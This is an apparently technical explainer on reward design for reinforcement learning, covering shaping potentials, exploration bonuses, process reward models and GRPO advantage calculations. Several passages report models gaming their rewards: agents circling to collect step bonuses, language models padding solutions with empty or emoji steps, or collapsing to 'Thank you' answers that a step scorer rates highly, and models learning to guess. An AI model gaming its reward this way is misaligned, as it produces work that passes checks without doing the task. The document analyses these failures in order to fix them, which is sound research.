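The circling agent, like the agent in the corridor, was responding sensibly to its reward. When the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, stepping into the goal from the next square earns 1.02, while walking around the room taking five steps forward for every turn earns almost 1.7. A bonus for every step therefore rewards delay, because the total grows with the length of the episode.

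A single bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key can't accumulate like this, so it's much safer, but it can still change which route is best. Suppose the agent can reach the goal in 5 steps directly, or in 15 steps by a route that picks up an unnecessary key on the fifth step. The direct route earns 0.96. The longer one earns 0.87 for the goal and 0.19 for the key, a total of 1.06, so the agent takes the detour. It still reaches the goal, and where the task requires the key, there may be no detour to take.

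The designer can remove even this distortion by replacing the bonus with a potential that equals 0.2 while the agent holds the key. The agent then gets 0.198 for picking up the key, loses 0.002 for each further step it holds the key, and loses 0.2 when the episode ends. If the designer leaves out these deductions, only the one-time bonus remains.

### Using a model only for the potential

Generated rewards can also have this form from the start. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, two pictures of a robot's surroundings and ask which is closer to a stated goal. A second, smaller network learns from these answers to score each picture. Müller and Kudenko squash the score to between 0 and 0.9, so that it stays below the goal reward of 1, set it to zero at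 the end of the episode, and use it as the potential. If the vision-language model is wrong, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy stays the same.

They compared this with adding the learned score directly to the task reward. On two simulated robot tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, the two methods helped about equally. On pressing a button, turning on a burner and switching on a light, adding the score directly interfered with learning, while using it as a potential still improved on the sparse reward alone.

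The model's labels were often poor. It judged 59% of pairs correctly on the button task, and on two other tasks it did no better than always choosing the same position would. On those two tasks the potential helped only slightly, but performance didn't fall below that of the sparse reward. In a separate test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a labeler that was always wrong, and the agents learned more slowly at first but still learned the task. The main comparisons used only five runs each, but they fit the theory well and are good evidence for putting an unreliable model's judgment in the potential rather than in the reward itself.

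### Bonuses for exploring

A designer who doesn't know which states are promising can reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar ones. The simplest method counts visits to each state and gives a smaller bonus each time the agent returns. Large environments rarely repeat a state exactly, so Random Network Distillation (RND) estimates unfamiliarity with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first network's output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the prediction error, which is high in unfamiliar states and falls as the second network trains on them.

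Bonuses based on prediction error have a weakness called the noisy TV problem. Suppose an agent earns the squared error of its prediction of a coin flip, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent watches. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching coin flips forever is worth 25, so the agent would choose it over a goal worth 1. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with RND tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls". Wang points out that the dark room is the opposite case, in which an agent rewarded for predictability settled where nothing surprising happened.

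The size of the bonus matters too. Wang and colleagues tried RND on a small key-and-door grid that agents solve without help. A bonus coefficient of 0.01 left the success rate at 100%, but 0.1 cut it to about 15%. On the larger grid, where agents did need help, none of the three coefficients they tried got the success rate above 1%.

### Taking the bonus back

An exploration bonus depends on the agent's whole history, so it isn't a difference of potentials between states. Researchers have proposed several methods to keep the bonus from changing the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent rarely reaches any task reward without exploring for it.

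Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) multiplies the bonus by a number that falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training, so the agent learns from the task reward alone in the last part. In the test, the bonus reached zero halfway through. The agents did well at first, got worse as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered.

Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) lets the agent keep its bonuses until the last step of the episode and then subtracts them all. Because of discounting, the final charge has to be much larger than the bonuses were. If $U_0$ is their discounted total at the start and the episode has $N$ steps, the charge is

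$$\frac{U_0}{\gamma^{N-1}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a discounted total of 1, the term that cancels the bonuses is about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. The cancellation is exact in theory, but the agent's value network has to learn from that number. Agents trained with PBIM never earned any task reward in the game.

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) can subtract each bonus after a fixed delay, which keeps the subtracted amounts small. The best delay in the test was a single step, so the agent lost each bonus almost immediately. GRM still did significantly worse than plain random network distillation (RND).

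Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, leaves the bonus alone unless it would change which actions look good. It keeps separate estimates of the value from the task, marked $E$, and from the bonus, marked $I$. Here $V$ is the value of following the current policy and $Q$ the value of taking a particular action first. With $F$ as the original bonus, the method calculates

$$\Delta = (V_E + V_I) - \bigl(Q_E + F + \gamma V_I(s')\bigr)$$

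which is how far the action falls short of the current policy when task and bonus are counted together. If the action is worse on the task alone, the correction is $\min(0, \Delta - \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. Otherwise it is $\max(0, \Delta)$.

Suppose the policy is worth 5 from the task and 2 from bonuses, for a total of 7. An action worth 4 from the task and 4 from bonuses totals 8, so it would look better than the policy despite earning less from the task. The method therefore subtracts slightly more than 1 from the action's bonus. If the action brought only 2.5 in bonuses, its total of 6.5 would already be below 7, and the agent would keep the whole bonus. Unlike PIES, the method lets the agent earn bonuses until the end of training, and unlike PBIM, it doesn't require the total bonus to be the same whatever the agent does.

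The guarantee depends on good value estimates, which the agent doesn't have early in training. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a second version that phases the correction in gradually. It scored highest and beat plain RND (p = 0.038). This is fairly weak evidence, since it comes from one game and one kind of bonus and is one of many comparisons in the paper. The failures of the earlier methods are more informative, because those methods all preserve the best policy in theory but didn't help the agent find it.

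### Scores for each step of reasoning

For language models that solve mathematics problems, the usual added reward comes from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Unlike a reward for the final answer alone, these scores show where an argument went wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the standard objective as the expected sum of the scores over all steps. Under this objective, the number of steps matters as much as their quality.

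If every step's score is positive, each extra step adds to the total reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using step scores from a process reward model in addition to a reward for correct answers. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some with only a single word or an emoji, and it ended up less accurate than a model rewarded only for correct answers. One solution received a total of 146, even though the process reward model gave its pointless final steps only 0.12 to 0.20 each, because these low scores still added to the total.

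Making every score negative creates the opposite problem, because each extra step lowers the total. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the process reward as the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct, which is never above zero. If each step has a probability of 0.9, it adds about −0.11. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a correct solution in 20 steps earns 1 − 2.11 = −1.11, while a wrong answer in a single step earns −0.11. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models learned to add correct but unnecessary steps, and others in which they learned to write extremely few.

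Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so steps that score below the threshold are penalized and the rest receive nothing. The other rewards the difference between neighboring steps' scores, so most of the scores cancel in the sum, much as potentials do. They report that both corrections stabilized training. The cap removes the reward for padding, but a model can still avoid further penalties by stopping early.

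### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) scores a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero. The table compares this with summing for a solution whose third step is wrong.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
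| Return with the sum | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Return with the minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the return is the sum of the step scores, even the wrong step has a positive return, because a good score follows it. Adding another step worth 0.9 would raise the sum from 1.9 to 2.8 but leave the minimum at −0.5, so padding doesn't increase the return when the minimum is used instead.

In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum collapsed at step 25. With the minimum, the model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 39.5 to 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 it reached with a reward for correct answers only. But those scores come from the best saved version, and the run with the minimum also began to fail at step 270. The model's answers shrank to "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the process reward model scored them highly because it judged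 each step without taking into account that no more steps followed.

Taking the minimum doesn't remove the incentive to stop early. If each step has a 95% chance of being sound, a ten-step solution has a 60% chance of containing no bad step, while a one-step answer has a 95% chance. Some reward therefore has to depend on solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues added such a reward by checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems, which kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Stability is the better reason to include checked answers, because nearly all of the gain came from one of the five tests, and the average over the other four rose only from 45.4 to 46.0.

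### More signal without an added reward

Designers can also keep the reward as it is and change the data the agent learns from. In hindsight relabeling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, the software changes the goal after the attempt. If a robot should push a block to point A but pushes it to point B, the software stores the attempt a second time with B as the goal, which makes it a success. The method needs a policy that takes the goal as an input, and a reward that the software can calculate for any goal. It's harder to apply to mathematics, because when a model wrongly answers 41, the software has no ready-made question to which 41 is the right answer.

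The relabeled attempts are biased when outcomes depend on chance, because the software picks the goal after seeing the result. Suppose one action reaches B 10% of the time and another reaches it 80% of the time, and the agent tries both while aiming for A. The software assigns goal B only to the attempts that ended there, so both actions reach B every time in the relabeled data, and the agent can't learn which is more reliable. Without randomness this bias disappears, but the agent still practices most on goals it already reaches. If the robot never touches the block, every relabeled goal is to leave the block where it is, and doing nothing achieves that.

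A curriculum starts with easier versions of the task. In the earlier example of ten two-way choices, random guessing succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. If the agent starts just before the last two choices, it succeeds a quarter of the time, and 90% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success. Once it has learned those two choices, the designer moves the start back by two more, and the pass rate is again about a quarter. Five such stages cover the whole task.

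The bias here comes from the mix of cases. The reward for each case is unchanged, but training maximizes the average reward over the cases the agent sees, and a behavior that works on easy cases may fail on the rest. For example, suppose a pattern is ten times as common in fraudulent payments as in honest ones. If half the payments in a fraud detector's curriculum are fraudulent, a payment with this pattern is fraudulent 91% of the time. At the real base rate of 1%, it's fraudulent only 9% of the time, so a detector that has learned to flag the pattern will mostly raise false alarms until it trains on the real mix.

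## What happens when only a few attempts in a group succeed?

When a designer can't make a task easier, GRPO has to learn from whatever successes occur. On a hard question, perhaps one attempt in sixteen succeeds, or none. With a pass-or-fail reward, the number of successes in a group determines every advantage in it, so we can calculate the exact training signal from a rare success.

### Groups where every attempt fails

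If a model solves a question with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a 1% pass rate and 16 attempts, this is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%. Such a group gives no update, like any group whose rewards are all equal. (An added reward that varies among the failures breaks the tie, with the risks described in the previous section.)

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this calculation to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. With groups of 8, 44% of groups would give no update. *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the all-fail groups during an actual training run, where they made up more than half of all groups early on.

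Larger groups help but take more compute. At a 1% pass rate, a group of 64 contains at least one success 47% of the time. Bay and Yearick also calculated how many attempts a group needs before its average update reaches 95% of what an unlimited number of attempts would give. A question the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts, and one it solves 5% of the time needs 69. With the usual 8 attempts, the harder question gets only 54% of the full update. Using one group size therefore weakens the updates from hard questions, where successes are already scarce.

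### One success in sixteen

Suppose a group contains $n^+$ successes with reward 1 and $n^-$ failures with reward 0. The mean reward is $n^+/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n^+n^-}/G$. A success exceeds the mean by $n^-/G$, and a failure falls short of it by $n^+/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$\hat{A}^+ = \sqrt{\frac{n^-}{n^+}}, \qquad \hat{A}^- = -\sqrt{\frac{n^+}{n^-}}$$

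When only one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$ and each failure gets −0.26. When eight succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. The lone success therefore gets almost four times the weight of a success in the balanced group, although both earned the same reward.

The reverse happens when the model nearly always succeeds. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) notes that the few failures get very large negative advantages, which can make the corrections unstable. For example, a single failure in a group of 16 gets an advantage of −3.87.

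In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (GRPO Done Right), which removes the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is then 0.94, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.06.

### Are rare successes amplified or muted?

Papers disagree on this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages in groups where nearly all attempts have the same outcome. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) concludes that the update shrinks towards zero in the same groups.

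Part of the difference is that Mishra and colleagues analyze the version without the division. But the two claims also measure different things, the weight of a single attempt and the update from the whole group. Bay and Yearick show that the group's update under GRPO is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{n^+n^-}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction that makes the successful attempts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the failures. Without the division, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$. The table shows both measures for groups of 16.

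| Successes | GRPO: each success | GRPO: each failure | GRPO: whole group | No division: each success | No division: each failure | No division: whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 | +0.94 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 | +0.06 | −0.94 | 0.06 |

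The lone success has a larger advantage than a success in a balanced group, with or without dividing by the standard deviation. But it is only one attempt, so the factor for the whole group is about half that of a balanced group under GRPO and about a quarter under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

A third baseline is the update that would raise the average pass rate fastest. Dr. GRPO follows this update on average, apart from a constant factor. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that GRPO with large groups instead raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 10 at a 1% pass rate and 2 at 50%, so GRPO weights a small gain five times as much on a question with a 1% pass rate. With groups of 16, the ratio is only about two, because most groups at a 1% pass rate give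 no update.

It's less clear how much this matters in practice. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. But *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model and found little difference after 80 steps. The version without the division reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. Another version divided by the group's mean reward, which would give a lone success in 16 an advantage of 15. Eighty steps is a short run, so the versions might diverge later.

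### A sound solution or a lucky guess

The large weight helps when the rare success is a sound solution. If a model finds a valid proof once in 16 tries, that attempt is its only example of how to solve the problem. However, $\bar{s}_+$ then comes from a single attempt, so the update also reinforces anything else in that attempt, including its mistakes.

The verifier may also have accepted a lucky guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, divide the pass rate into two parts:

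$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability of reaching the right answer by reasoning, and $p_g$ is the probability of getting it some other way, such as guessing. Suppose $p_r$ is 10%. On a question with four options, $p_g$ is 25%, so the pass rate is 32.5% and reasoning accounts for less than a third of the successes. If a guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, reasoning accounts for 99% of the successes.

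The problem can be worse on questions with many possible answers than on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing gives about four successes in a group of 16, and each has an advantage of only 1.73. If the model instead guesses a whole number between −10 and 10, it is right once in 21 tries. A model guessing this way gets exactly one success in 37% of its groups of 16, and that guess receives the full advantage of 3.87.

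A lucky guess doesn't always teach the model to guess more, though. If all 16 attempts are guesses, their advantages sum to zero, so the update favors the correct answer over the wrong ones but not guessing in general. But if eight attempts are guesses, one of them correct, and the other eight use reasoning and fail, the guesses have a total advantage of +2.07 and the reasoned attempts −2.07, so the model shifts towards guessing. When reasoning succeeds more often than guessing, groups that favor reasoning outweigh groups like this one on average. The risk is therefore greatest early in training, on questions where the model's reasoning does worse than chance. Removing the division makes the shift smaller but doesn't reverse it.

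### How many questions can a model guess?

Wang, Basu and colleagues looked for guessable answers in MATH-7.5K, a training set of competition problems that aren't multiple choice. They sorted the answers by form and classed 55.95% of the 7,399 they could read as coming from a small set of possible answers.

That figure depends heavily on the cutoff they chose. They counted a category as small if a random guess had at least a 0.5% chance of being right. Whole numbers from −100 to 100 meet this cutoff only after rounding, since the chance is 1 in 201, and without this category the share would be 33%. Small whole numbers, where a guess has a 1-in-21 chance, make up 24% of the set.

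Guessing common answers works a little better than these odds suggest. Always answering "2" would be right on 2.69% of the problems. The ten most common answers are correct for 20.6% of the problems, but a model picking one of the ten at random would be right only about 2% of the time. The paper reports 20.6% as such a model's score, which is impossible if the best single answer scores 2.69%. Lucky guesses are therefore possible on a large part of MATH-7.5K but common on a much smaller part.

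### SignBalance

The remedy that Wang, Basu and colleagues propose, SignBalance, gives every success the same advantage and scales the failures so that the total is zero:

$$\hat{A}^+ = 1, \qquad \hat{A}^- = -\frac{n^+}{n^-}$$

Under SignBalance, a lone success in 16 attempts has an advantage of 1, compared with 3.87 under GRPO, and each failure has −0.07. A lone failure has −15, almost four times its advantage under GRPO. A group with no successes still gives no update. The factor for the whole group is $n^+/G$, which rises from 0.06 with one success to 0.94 with 15. SignBalance therefore reduces the credit for a lucky guess by giving less weight to all hard questions, including those where the rare success was sound.

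The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model trained on MATH problems with groups of 16. DAPO is a version of GRPO that replaces uninformative groups.

| Test | GRPO | DAPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | **49.89** | 48.82 | 49.66 |
| MATH-500 | **56.60** | 55.40 | 53.60 |
| Minerva-Math | 6.25 | 6.25 | **8.46** |
| OlympiadBench | 7.07 | 8.48 | **8.83** |
| MMLU-math | 52.94 | **55.88** | 54.14 |
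| SAT-Math | 65.62 | **71.88** | **71.88** |
| AQuA | 29.53 | **36.22** | 35.43 |
| AMC | 6.02 | 7.23 | **10.84** |
| Average | 34.24 | 36.27 | **36.61** |

SignBalance has the highest average score, but it leads DAPO by only 0.34 points and isn't the best method on GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-math or AQuA. Some of its larger gains, such as those over GRPO on SAT-Math and AMC, appear to amount to only four questions each, because the scores fit tests of 64 and 83 questions. For each method, the researchers also reported the saved version with the highest average on these same tests, which makes small differences even less reliable.

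With a 3-billion-parameter model and a partly different set of tests, SignBalance averaged 43.78, GRPO 42.80 and DAPO 42.60. SignBalance led on seven of the eight tests, and DAPO led on MATH-500. For a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching, SignBalance had the best average among seven systems but lost to StepSearch on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts. That comparison included neither DAPO nor plain GRPO as a separate entry, so it is weaker evidence about the update itself.

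SignBalance may work partly by making the model more consistent on questions it can already solve, and its pattern of gains may not come from giving less credit for guessing. Giving successes +1 and failures −1, which already removes the extra weight on rare successes, raised the small model's average by only 0.85 points over GRPO. Scaling the failures, which puts much more weight on the last few mistakes in easy questions, added another 1.52 points.

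### Weakening the updates from failures

When rewards are sparse, failures far outnumber successes. To address this, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, propose Hysteretic Policy Optimization, which changes GRPO in three ways. It removes the division by the standard deviation, multiplies every negative advantage by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and divides each response's contribution by the batch's average length instead of the response's own. Dividing by each response's own length, as GRPO does, dilutes the penalty on long wrong answers.

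An adaptive version, A-HPO, sets $\alpha$ to the number of positive advantages in the batch divided by the number of negative ones, but never below 0.4 or above 1. If every group has one success in 16, the ratio is 1/15, so $\alpha$ is 0.4. The success's advantage stays at 0.94, and each failure's advantage changes from −0.063 to −0.025.

Mishra and colleagues prove that the advantages in a group already sum to zero, so the 15 failures together weigh exactly as much as the one success. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the success outweighs them by 2.5 to 1, though Sana and colleagues describe this as restoring balance between successes and failures. Failures could still dominate under HPO's length rule if they are longer than successes, because the rule counts each token equally. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a heuristic, and the case for it has to rest on the experiments.

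The main test was TeleLogs, where a model has to find the cause of a fault in a 5G network from the network's measurements. The model tested was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained on worked examples.

| Method | Final reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |
| HPO, $\alpha = 0$ | 0.71 | 16 |
| HPO, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.83 | 653 |
| HPO, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.72 | 696 |
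| A-HPO | 0.84 | 686 |

With $\alpha = 1$, HPO kept its other two changes but did no better than GRPO, so most of its gain comes from giving failed attempts less weight. Ignoring failed attempts completely made the model give very short answers.

Results were mixed on Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With four numbers, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.65 with A-HPO and 0.58 with GRPO. On the same task with a 3-billion-parameter model, A-HPO led 0.54 to 0.40 after 200 steps, but both methods reached 0.58 by step 1,000. When the smaller model used three numbers, GRPO eventually overtook A-HPO, 0.93 to 0.91.

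Sana and colleagues report that A-HPO's gains are largest where rewards are sparsest, but the hardest case, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four numbers, doesn't fit this pattern. A-HPO was slightly behind after 200 steps and only 0.03 ahead at the end. The method also can't learn from groups where every attempt fails, and a lucky guess keeps its full positive advantage.

### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

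TRiMS trains models to reason briefly by cutting off long attempts, which causes many more failures. To stop the few successes from getting excessive weight, Bian and colleagues still subtract the group's mean reward but divide by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. In their runs this halved the largest advantage, from 3.75 to 1.88. (The 3.75 instead of 3.87 fits software that divides by 15 rather than 16 when it computes the variance.)

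Every group in a batch has the same divisor, so questions get the same relative weights as in Dr. GRPO, but the size of the step still depends on the batch. If all the questions had a 1% pass rate, the batch's standard deviation would be 0.10, and a single success in 16 attempts would have an advantage of 9.4, more than under GRPO. TRiMS avoids this by first removing the groups where all attempts have the same result. Every remaining group has a pass rate of at least 1 in 16, which keeps the advantage at or below 3.87.

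Bian and colleagues compared the two divisors with all other settings equal. Training reward was similar at first, but with the group's own divisor it dropped sharply near step 280. Accuracy on AMC, a set of competition problems, fell below 5% during that run but stayed above 10% with the batch's divisor. They attribute the difference to clipping, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability. Large advantages reach that limit quickly, so much of the signal is wasted. The paper's headline result, over 80% fewer tokens with slightly better accuracy, comes from the whole method and can't be credited to the divisor. The divisor also doesn't help separate sound solutions from guesses.

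### Replacing the groups that give no update

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) discards groups where all attempts succeed or all fail, and samples new ones until the batch is full. This keeps uninformative groups out of the batch, but the model still has to generate them. At a 1% pass rate, it takes an average of 6.7 groups of 16, or 108 attempts, to get one usable group. At 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 attempts.

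At a 1% pass rate, 93% of usable groups contain exactly one success. Dynamic sampling therefore trains the model on more of the groups in which GRPO puts the greatest weight on a single attempt, and a lucky guess is enough to make a group usable. DAPO averaged two points more than GRPO on the small Qwen model above, but it also changes the clipping limits, so resampling may not explain all of the gain.

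### Rewarding at least one success in several attempts

The last approach changes what counts as success. If a user can check several answers and keep a correct one, it may be enough for one of $k$ attempts to succeed. The probability of this is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is

$$k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

The factor $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, so a success counts most when they are likely to fail. Thrampoulidis and colleagues estimate this factor from the other attempts in the group. If the group contains fewer than $k-1$ failures, any $k$ of its attempts must include a success, so the successes get no weight.

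They also derive a general formula for how much weight an update gives to a small gain in pass rate when groups are very large. The table shows this weight for the methods in this section, scaled to equal 1 at a 50% pass rate.

| Update | At 5% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| No division, or division by the batch's spread | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HPO with $\alpha = 0.6$ | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
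| SignBalance | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| At least one success in 8 | 89 | 1 | 0.0000001 |

Optimizing for at least one success in eight attempts directs nearly all learning to hard questions, and the model stops improving on questions it solves half the time. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe a remedy by Chen and colleagues, which mixes the advantages from this objective with the ordinary ones so that easier questions keep some weight.

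This objective still gives no update when every attempt in a group fails, and it rewards guessing more. A model that picks at random among four options gets at least one success in eight attempts 90% of the time, so learning to solve the question would raise its reward only slightly. The objective is therefore better suited to problems such as proofs or programs, where a guess almost never passes and a checker can pick out the attempt that worked.

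## Why do agents learn to give one answer to everything?

Guessing earns the most reward when one answer is right more often than the others, or is easier to get right. An agent may then learn to give the same answer to every case. This constant-answer policy may be the best one available under the reward, or training may settle on it even though another policy would earn more. To tell which, we first need to know when a constant answer earns the most reward.

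### The threshold in a reward table

A detector that answers "positive" or "negative" can be right or wrong in two ways each, so four rewards define its task: $r_{TP}$ for a true positive, $r_{FP}$ for a false positive, $r_{TN}$ for a correct "negative" and $r_{FN}$ for a missed positive case. Let $p$ be the probability that the case is positive, given the evidence the agent has. The average reward for each answer is

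$$\text{positive: } p\,r_{TP} + (1-p)\,r_{FP} \qquad\quad \text{negative: } p\,r_{FN} + (1-p)\,r_{TN}$$

If a right answer earns more than a wrong one in both kinds of case, "positive" is the better answer when

$$p > \frac{r_{TN} - r_{FP}}{(r_{TN} - r_{FP}) + (r_{TP} - r_{FN})}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from the same principle, that the best prediction for an example is the class with the lowest expected cost. Every reward table therefore implies a decision threshold, even if its designer never considered one. The threshold depends only on the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong answers within each class, so adding 5 to both rewards for positive cases doesn't change it.

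If each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0, the threshold is one half, and always answering "negative" is optimal whenever the evidence never raises the probability of a positive above that. For the fraud detector with a base rate of 1%, reaching the threshold takes evidence 99 times as likely in a fraudulent payment as in an honest one. If catching a fraud earned 10 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 1/11, and evidence about ten times as likely in a fraudulent payment would be enough.

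Balancing the labels also helps. When half the cases are positive, $p$ averages one half, so unless it is exactly one half in every case, it is above one half in some cases and below in others. A constant answer is then optimal only if the evidence doesn't help distinguish positive cases from negative ones. This argument assumes that both answers are equally hard to get right.

### When "positive" is harder to get right

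Suppose a positive answer earns its reward only if the agent also gets some further detail right, such as the type of fraud. It manages this with probability $q$ when the case really is positive. A positive answer now earns $pq$ on average and a negative one earns $1-p$, so the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{1}{1+q}$$

With $q = 0.25$, the agent should answer "positive" only when it is more than 80% sure. Balancing the labels doesn't prevent this, because the threshold depends on $q$, which the labels don't affect.

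For example, suppose that, given the evidence, half the cases have a 70% chance of being positive and the other half have a 30% chance, so the labels are balanced. The table gives the average reward per case.

| Policy | Reward for the right label | Positive also needs the right detail, $q = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Always "negative" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The evidence is just as good in both columns, but in the second the agent earns more by ignoring it.

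However, $q$ measures a skill that training could improve. If the agent learned to get the detail right 80% of the time, following the evidence would earn 0.63 and beat the constant answer. But an agent that always answers "negative" never attempts the detail, so it gets no reward for improving at it. The constant answer may therefore be the best policy at the agent's current skill and still keep the agent from learning a much better one.

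### A code checker that leaned towards "safe"

*VULPO* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a milder form of this problem in a language model that looks for security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. According to the paper, if correct answers on vulnerable and safe code earn the same reward, the model collects its reward mainly from safe code, where a correct answer is easier, and misses more vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues built their dataset from pairs, each containing the same function before and after a security patch, so a shortage of vulnerable code can't explain this.

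They describe their training set of 15,760 samples as balanced, and the available counts support this. The test set, built the same way from later patches, has 984 vulnerable functions out of 1,970 (49.9%). Before reinforcement learning, they also gave the model a short round of supervised training on correct solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. On the test set, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 63% of vulnerable functions and about 66% of patched ones. At those rates, keeping only correct solutions would have left the mix nearly balanced, with 49% of them concerning vulnerable code.

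A correct "vulnerable" answer was much harder to give than a correct "safe" one, though, because it had to identify the particular weakness. Flawfinder, an older code-scanning tool that looks for calls to risky functions, flagged 204 of the 984 vulnerable functions but identified the actual weakness in only 16 of them. With $q$ at 16/204, or about 8%, the threshold is 0.93. The pairs also make any high threshold hard to reach, since the patched function may differ from the vulnerable one by a single check.

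Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a reward for only the right label and, to a small extent, correct formatting. This did not push the model towards answering "safe", and the share of vulnerabilities it correctly identified rose from 29% to 45%. This fits the rule, because the threshold stays at one half when only the label counts. But the model could also earn the reward by guessing "vulnerable" and describing the wrong weakness, and it ended up slightly worse than a model with only supervised training.

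### Paying more for the harder answer

Their remedy has two parts. The first is a more detailed reward, based on the judgment of another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which is given the official description of the vulnerability and the patch. A correct answer earns 0.6 and a wrong one loses 0.6. The model being trained can earn up to 0.2 more for pointing to the right lines of code, and another 0.2 for an analysis that matches the description.

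The second part multiplies the rewards, including the penalties, by a weight that depends on difficulty. For vulnerable code, this includes a label weight $w$ greater than 1. If every "vulnerable" answer on patched code counts as wrong, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{1}{1+wq}$$

Using the earlier example, with $q = 0.25$ and cases at 70% and 30%:

| Label weight | Threshold | Best answer at 70% | Best answer at 30% |
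|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Safe | Safe |
| 4 | 0.50 | Vulnerable | Safe |
| 12 | 0.25 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

A weight of $1/q$ brings the threshold back to one half. If the weight is too large, the best policy is again to give a constant answer, this time "vulnerable". The right weight also changes during training. If the model gets better at identifying weaknesses and $q$ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the threshold under a fixed weight of 4 falls from 0.50 to 0.33, which starts to encourage false alarms.

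The experiments followed the same pattern. With a small label weight, the model missed many vulnerabilities. Raising the weight increased recall considerably while precision stayed stable, but raising it too far produced many more false positives and lowered overall accuracy.

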